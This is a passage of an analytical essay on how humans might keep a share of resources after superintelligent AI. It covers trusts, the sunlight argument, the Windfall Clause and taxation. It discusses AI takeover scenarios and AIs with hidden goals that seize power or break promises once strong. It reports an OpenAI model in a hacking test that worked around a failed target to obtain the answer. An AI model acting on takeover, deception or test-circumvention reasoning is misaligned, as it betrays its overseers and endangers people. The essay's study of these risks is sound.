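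Reputation would help with claims that people can check soon enough. If two agents disagree about next month's profits, the client can wait a month and see who was right. But if they agree about everything that will happen this year and disagree about whether a contract will ruin her in ten years, she can't wait that long to find out. An agent that planned to betray her only once would also have a perfect record until it did.

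An agent with very simple instructions, such as to hold the same fraction of every listed company and never sell more than 1% a year, would be easier to check. The client or a court could compare its holdings with the rule without judging whether a clever investment was wise. The client would miss some of the best returns, but she could accept a somewhat smaller share in exchange for an agent she could supervise.

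A strict trust could also stop the client herself from selling. Trammell and Patel expect families to use trusts more, because heirs who spent their capital could never replace it. A trust would also protect her from an AI that could talk her into signing anything, since her signature would no longer be enough to sell. But if she couldn't overrule the trustee, she would have less control over a bad one, and a persuasive AI would try to influence whoever could replace the trustee.

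## Shares given by choice or agreed in advance

Even if people had no useful work and AI systems ignored their property claims, they could still get a share of what those systems produced. A superintelligence might give them a share because it cared about them, or because it had promised to when it was weaker. As long as humans governed, they could also tax the AI economy and give the money to people who needed it.

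### The price of Earth's sunlight

The hopeful argument about gifts begins with how little humans would need. A superintelligence that wanted as much energy as possible might surround the Sun with solar collectors, a structure known as a Dyson sphere. To keep Earth alive, it would have to leave a gap for our sunlight. From the Sun, Earth looks like a disc of radius *R*, and by the time sunlight gets here it has spread over a sphere of radius *d*, Earth's distance from the Sun. Earth's share of the light is therefore:

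π*R*² / 4π*d*² = (6.4 × 10⁶ m)² / (4 × (1.5 × 10¹¹ m)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

This is about 4.5 parts in ten billion. Some people conclude that no superintelligence would bother to destroy us for so little.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, replies with the example of Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion. The same fraction of his fortune is $77.18, and he won't send it to you just because he would hardly notice the loss. Likewise, the AI would need some reason to give up even a tiny share of sunlight. Offering to buy the sunlight wouldn't help much either. Yudkowsky compares this to selling Arnault an Oreo cookie for $77. Even if Arnault valued a cookie that highly, he could buy one for less somewhere else.

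Readers pointed out that Arnault does give money away, and one put his donations at around $100 million, more than a million times the $77. Yudkowsky's narrower point is that Arnault gives to causes he has chosen. If he gave $77 to every possible cause, he would run out of money after about 2.2 billion of them.

Another reader objected that Arnault refuses partly because billions of people could make the same request, whereas an AI would have to spare only one Earth. But other beings might also ask the AI for help, such as older AI systems in need. Unlike most other causes the AI could support, humans would already exist and would have built the AI's ancestors. These differences give an AI a reason to notice us, but they don't guarantee that it would care about us.

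The size of the solar system matters little here, because an AI that cared about people could feed them from Earth alone, and an indifferent one would have no reason to feed them however much energy it had. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, or roughly five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Growing food wastes most of the light that falls on a field, but Earth receives enough to make up for that.

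Yudkowsky also has to explain why an AI would want even the last bit of sunlight. He argues that companies will keep training AIs to try harder, because an AI content with one solar panel would earn them nothing. His example is an OpenAI model that took a hacking test in which the target had failed to start. The model started a new copy of the target and made it print the answer. This is good evidence that training can produce persistence, but it does little to show that a persistent system would want unlimited energy. His better argument is that an AI with many goals would want unlimited energy if more energy always helped with even one of them.

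### What slight concern could buy

Yudkowsky's co-author Nate Soares, in *But why would the AI kill us?*, accepts that some horses survived the arrival of the car because people like them. Humans would be equally safe with an AI that enjoyed having them around more than anything else it could make from the same atoms, but he doesn't think anybody knows how to build such an AI. An indifferent AI could collect the sunlight and also burn the biosphere for fuel, and it might kill people to stop them from building a rival superintelligence.

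Commenting on *But why would the AI kill us?*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano guessed that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by not sparing humans. To spare them, it would mainly have to expand slowly enough to keep Earth habitable, which he expects would delay it by something more like a month than a year. With so little to gain, even a very weak preference about whether humans lived would determine what the AI did. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting the environment.

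Christiano thinks a weak preference of this kind is fairly likely. Humans are the only example of a highly intelligent species, and he estimates that they would spend more than a millionth of their resources on the wishes of weaker creatures. AI systems learn from human writing, and their developers reward them for treating people well. If an AI has a huge number of loosely connected preferences, some of them may concern the people who made it. Training would be unlikely to remove a preference that took almost no resources to satisfy.

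One species is not much evidence. Christiano also accepts that evolution differs from AI training in an important way. Evolution shaped human kindness when our ancestors were much less capable, while developers keep training AI systems as the systems become smarter. If kindness were often a disadvantage in that training, it would eventually disappear.

Soares's main answer is that an AI could care about humans a little and still do something terrible to them. He says he might pay $5 to give all fish what they want, but not if he could instead spend it on turning them into creatures capable of friendship. An AI might similarly prefer to use the few resources it would give humans to make an improved version of us. *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from If Anyone Builds It, gives more examples. An AI might grant every human wish, including the first wish for everyone to die.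 It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematode worms.

Christiano replied that ordinary kindness is less strange than this, because most people would stop and try something else if the creatures they were trying to help hated it. Similarly, an AI that wanted to help humans could ask them whether they wanted to die. This partly persuaded Soares. He found it more plausible than before that an AI would change existing humans to suit itself instead of killing them, but he still doubted that it would help them in a way they would endorse.

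I find Christiano more convincing about murder than about the rest. An AI would hardly need subtle philosophy to learn that people don't want to die. But people disagree about how their children should live, and an AI helper with its own preferences could push them towards one answer without doing anything they refused.

### When caring leads to nothing

An AI that cares slightly about humans may still give them nothing. Suppose keeping Earth habitable would take 1 of the AI's billion units of energy, and the AI values a habitable Earth as much as *v* units spent on its favourite project. It will keep Earth habitable only if *v* is greater than 1. If *v* is 0.5, it will spend that unit on the project instead, even though it cares somewhat about humans.

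Low-energy substitutes make this worse. Suppose the AI could simulate some edited humans using almost no energy, and it considers this nine-tenths as good as the real Earth. Keeping the real Earth as well then adds only 0.1 × *v*, so *v* must be greater than 10.

The discussion *I think there's a fallacy in going from "slight caring" to "slight percentage of resources allocated"* includes a reply to this kind of objection. People often care about what they do to existing beings, as well as how the universe ends up. Even fairly strict utilitarians, who judge acts by their total effect on welfare, probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. An AI with a similar reluctance to kill would not accept the simulation as a substitute. But the same discussion notes that if tiny preferences matter, so do tiny preferences for doing something else with Earth.

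*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, considers only futures in which AIs that defy their developers have seized nearly all power. Preserving Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the AIs' resources. Keeping people alive in shelters would take less, and keeping them only as digital copies of their brains might take about a trillionth. The paper roughly estimates an 85% chance that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, and about a 20% chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough.

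After adding deaths from the takeover itself and from AIs that want to harm people, the notes estimate that about half of all people would die, with a 25% chance of human extinction. A reader who accepted the general reasoning put the chance that AIs would care even a little at no more than 10–15%. Nobody has data on this, so the numbers mainly show where the notes and the reader disagree.

Competition between AIs could make an AI lose much more by being kind. Suppose two AIs are equally large and each doubles in size every month. If one waits a month to protect Earth, its rival becomes twice as big, and the first AI's share of their combined resources falls from a half to a third. The delay barely reduces those combined resources in the long run, so almost all of the kinder AI's loss goes to its rival. Christiano thinks conflict of this kind is the most likely reason for humans to die after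 a takeover. The AIs could avoid it by agreeing to wait together, if each could check that the other was waiting.

An AI might also spare humans in the hope that someone else would reward it. Some writers suggest that it might meet aliens who would trade for living humans, or who would distrust an AI that had killed its makers. Christiano suggests that humans who succeeded in controlling AI could run simulations in which other AIs believed they had won a war, and reward those that treated the losers well. An AI that suspected it was in such a test might behave kindly. These ideas could justify giving humans a very small share of resources, but they depend on how an AI would reason about beings it had never met. Soares finds them implausible and thinks they have little to do with the hopes of most people who ask why an AI would kill them.

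### Living on somebody else's values

Unlike a trader, who can earn more by learning a skill or finding another buyer, a dependant gets whatever her provider wants her to have. If humans depended on an AI, its values would therefore matter more to them than its wealth. Suppose two AIs each set aside a billionth of their energy for humans. One wants people to feel happy and gives them drugs that keep them contented. The other wants people to run their own lives and gives them land, tools and power. Both are equally generous, but most people would much prefer to live under the second.

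Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, explain why the difference between no concern and slight concern could become so important. They imagine a planner who cares mostly about giving people cheap meat and slightly about animals. When the country is poor, the planner allows factory farming. As the country becomes richer, cheap meat matters less, and eventually the planner's slight concern for animals is enough reason to discourage factory farming. If a giver is extremely rich, the difference between giving 0.1% and 10% may hardly matter, as long as it gives something.

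So far, the way humans treat animals counts against the argument that a rich being will surely be kind if kindness costs it little. Rich countries could afford to treat pigs and chickens much better, and many of their citizens say they want to, but factory farming continues. People pay for some bonobo conservation, while others clear the forests where bonobos live. The reason may be that humans aren't rich enough yet, or that the concern people express in surveys doesn't change what they buy.

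Dependants also have trouble getting a gift changed if it doesn't suit them. If an AI built comfortable homes for everyone but allowed no children, people could complain, and a kind AI might listen. But threatening to leave or stop work would give them no leverage, since the AI wouldn't need their work. The AI would therefore decide how much their complaints counted.

### Selling power before it is gone

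Humans would bargain from a stronger position now, while AI systems still need them. Humans control the data centres and the electricity, and hold the legal right to switch a system off. They could trade some of this for a promised share of what AI produces later.

Such an agreement would be hard to enforce because the two sides would deliver at different times. Suppose people gave an AI control of the world's power stations in return for 1% of all future energy. They would hand over the power stations on the first day, while the AI would owe them energy every day after that. By then it might be strong enough to ignore any court, and it could keep the 1% without penalty. Humans could hand over one power station at a time and stop if an energy delivery was late, but they would have nothing left to withhold after handing over the last one.

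A promise could hold if the AI valued keeping its word, or if other powerful AIs would punish it for cheating. Soares argues that humans couldn't count on the AI valuing its word unless they understood it well enough to tell a real commitment from a lie. One reader of Grace's essay on ants noted that if humans could check an AI's intentions that well, they could probably use the same methods to build a safe AI, and then they would hardly need the deal.

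Deals look more practical if humans are the ones who hand over resources later. Suppose an AI has goals its developer never intended and thinks it has a 5% chance of seizing 100 units of resources. If it fails, it gets nothing, so an attempt would gain it 5 units on average. Humans could offer it 6 units for certain if it worked honestly and told them its real goals. The AI would do better by accepting, and most people would give up 6% of what they had to remove a 5% risk of losing everything, including their lives.

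This deal depends on the AI believing that humans will pay. Without the rights that Salib and Goldstein propose, a developer that learned of the AI's hidden goals could retrain it. Somebody would have to set up the payment in advance, for example in a trust that the developer couldn't empty. An AI that thought it was almost certain to win would turn down 6 units, so the best time to make the offer is while its chances are poor.

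According to Redwood Research, impatient AIs would be more likely to accept deals, because they would gain less from a takeover that took years and would value a payment they could have soon. The same impatience would make them worse rulers if they took over, because they would be less willing to delay their expansion for a month to keep Earth habitable.

### The Windfall Clause

Companies can also promise to share, and human courts can enforce those promises for now. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) propose in *The Windfall Clause* that AI developers sign a contract to give away part of any extremely large profits. In the Future of Life Institute's *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe*, O'Keefe says the donations would go to causes that benefit everyone. He defines a windfall as profits above 1% of gross world product, the combined output of all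 countries.

World output was $81 trillion in 2017, so on that figure a company would have to earn more than $810 billion a year. No company earns that much today. In a talk also called *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe says profits this large would probably require a fundamental breakthrough, such as AGI.

Because the threshold is so high, a company may think it has only a 1% chance of ever earning a windfall, in which case it gives up very little by promising part of one. A company that has already earned a windfall would be giving up real money. Bostrom and colleagues similarly argue that people have a reason to agree to share before they know whether they will win. Nobody knows who will build superintelligence, and most people would rather have secure control of their own life than a 10% chance of controlling ten lives.

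They also argue that fairness requires it. A girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI would face the risk of a disaster, so she should get some of the benefits if things go well.

How much she got would depend on the terms. Suppose a company earned $2.81 trillion in a year and had promised a fifth of its earnings above the $810 billion threshold. It would give away $400 billion, or about $53 for each of the 7.6 billion people alive in 2018. That could pay for many vaccines, but it wouldn't be enough for anyone to live on. The clause could replace wages only if the company grew enormously or promised much more.

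If the threshold applies to each company separately, a windfall could also go unshared. If ten AI companies each made a profit of 0.9% of gross world product, they would together make 9%, and none would owe anything. A company that spent all its income on new data centres might report no profit while becoming the most powerful organisation in the world. A contract could deal with both problems by counting the companies' profits together and defining profit broadly, but it would then be less clear that signing costs a company little.

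Owning shares in the companies would avoid the threshold. A government could buy or demand a stake in every large AI company and hold it in a public wealth fund, which owns investments on behalf of all citizens. If the fund owned a tenth of each of the ten companies, it would be entitled to a tenth of whatever they paid out, however small each one was. Citizens would then receive capital income without buying shares themselves. Alaska has done something similar with oil since 1982, paying residents a yearly dividend from a state investment fund.

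Both arrangements work only if someone can make the company pay. If a superintelligence ran the company, these arrangements would have the same weakness as the private shares in the dispute over owning galaxies.

### Taxes, and why a government would pass them on

A government can tax the AI economy and pay the money to people without any company's consent. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how rich the world would have to be for this to be easy. Giving $40,000 a year to each of 7.6 billion people would cost $304 trillion. For that to be only 5% of output, the world economy would have to reach about $6 quadrillion, 75 times its size in 2017. Output per person has doubled roughly every 35 years over the past century. At that rate, growth on this scale would take about two centuries. Robin Hanson thinks the economy might double every year, or even every month, once machines can match human minds.

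A 5% tax would be far less than most rich countries collect now, so the payments would be easy to afford. It is harder to explain why the people in charge would keep making them.

Governments have often treated their people better when they needed them. A ruler who wants tax revenue has a reason to build schools and roads, because educated workers who can get to work earn more. A ruler who needs soldiers has a reason not to anger too many of the families that supply them. Workers can strike, and police officers can refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI systems did the work, paid the taxes and made up the army, a government could ignore its citizens without losing much. Bostrom and colleagues warn that automated surveillance and security could let a regime survive without support from the public or even most of the elite. The regime's members could then keep a larger share of national output for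 themselves.

People's share could shrink without a coup. Suppose taxes on AI firms provide nearly all of a government's money, and parliament uses them to pay everyone a generous income. Each year, the firms ask for a slightly lower rate. Citizens can vote, but between elections they can't withhold anything the government needs. The payments might shrink for decades through laws passed in the usual way.

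Oil-rich countries offer a partial test of the pessimistic argument, because their governments can get rich without taxing many workers. In Equatorial Guinea, Teodoro Obiang had already ruled for more than a decade when companies found large oil fields offshore in the 1990s. The oil made the country one of the richest in Africa per person, but most of its people stayed poor while the ruling family became extremely wealthy, which roughly fits the argument.

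Norway found its first big oil field in 1969, when it already had free elections, independent courts and a capable civil service. It puts the state's oil revenue into a public fund that invests abroad, and governments are supposed to spend only the fund's expected real return, now about 3% a year. Norwegians still have good schools and hospitals and can still vote their government out.

So a government that gets money from sources other than its people doesn't always abandon them, and institutions that exist before the money arrives seem to matter a great deal. But Norway is an easier case than an AI economy would be, because oil reduced the government's need for its people's taxes but not for their labour. Most Norwegians have jobs and pay taxes, and the country would stop working without them.

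The small Gulf monarchies are a closer comparison. In Qatar, foreigners do most of the work, and citizens pay no income tax. Yet citizens get free healthcare, secure public jobs and other benefits, while the migrants who build the stadiums get far less. A government that served only the people whose labour it needed would treat the migrants best, so the ruling family seems to care more about who belongs to the country than about who does the work.

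This is encouraging for people who expect to be useless, as long as they qualify for a share. Qatari citizens live well as dependants, but they have little power to change the government if it decides to change who qualifies. They also share a religion, a language and often family ties with their rulers, and some of them serve in the army and police. A government that relied on AI systems for its security would need its citizens' loyalty much less.

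People would therefore do best to establish their claims while the government still needs them. Norway's parliament could vote to spend the whole fund next year, but its members know that voters could remove them and that the police would not keep them in office after a defeat. If AI systems had replaced the police, an election result would matter only if those systems enforced it.
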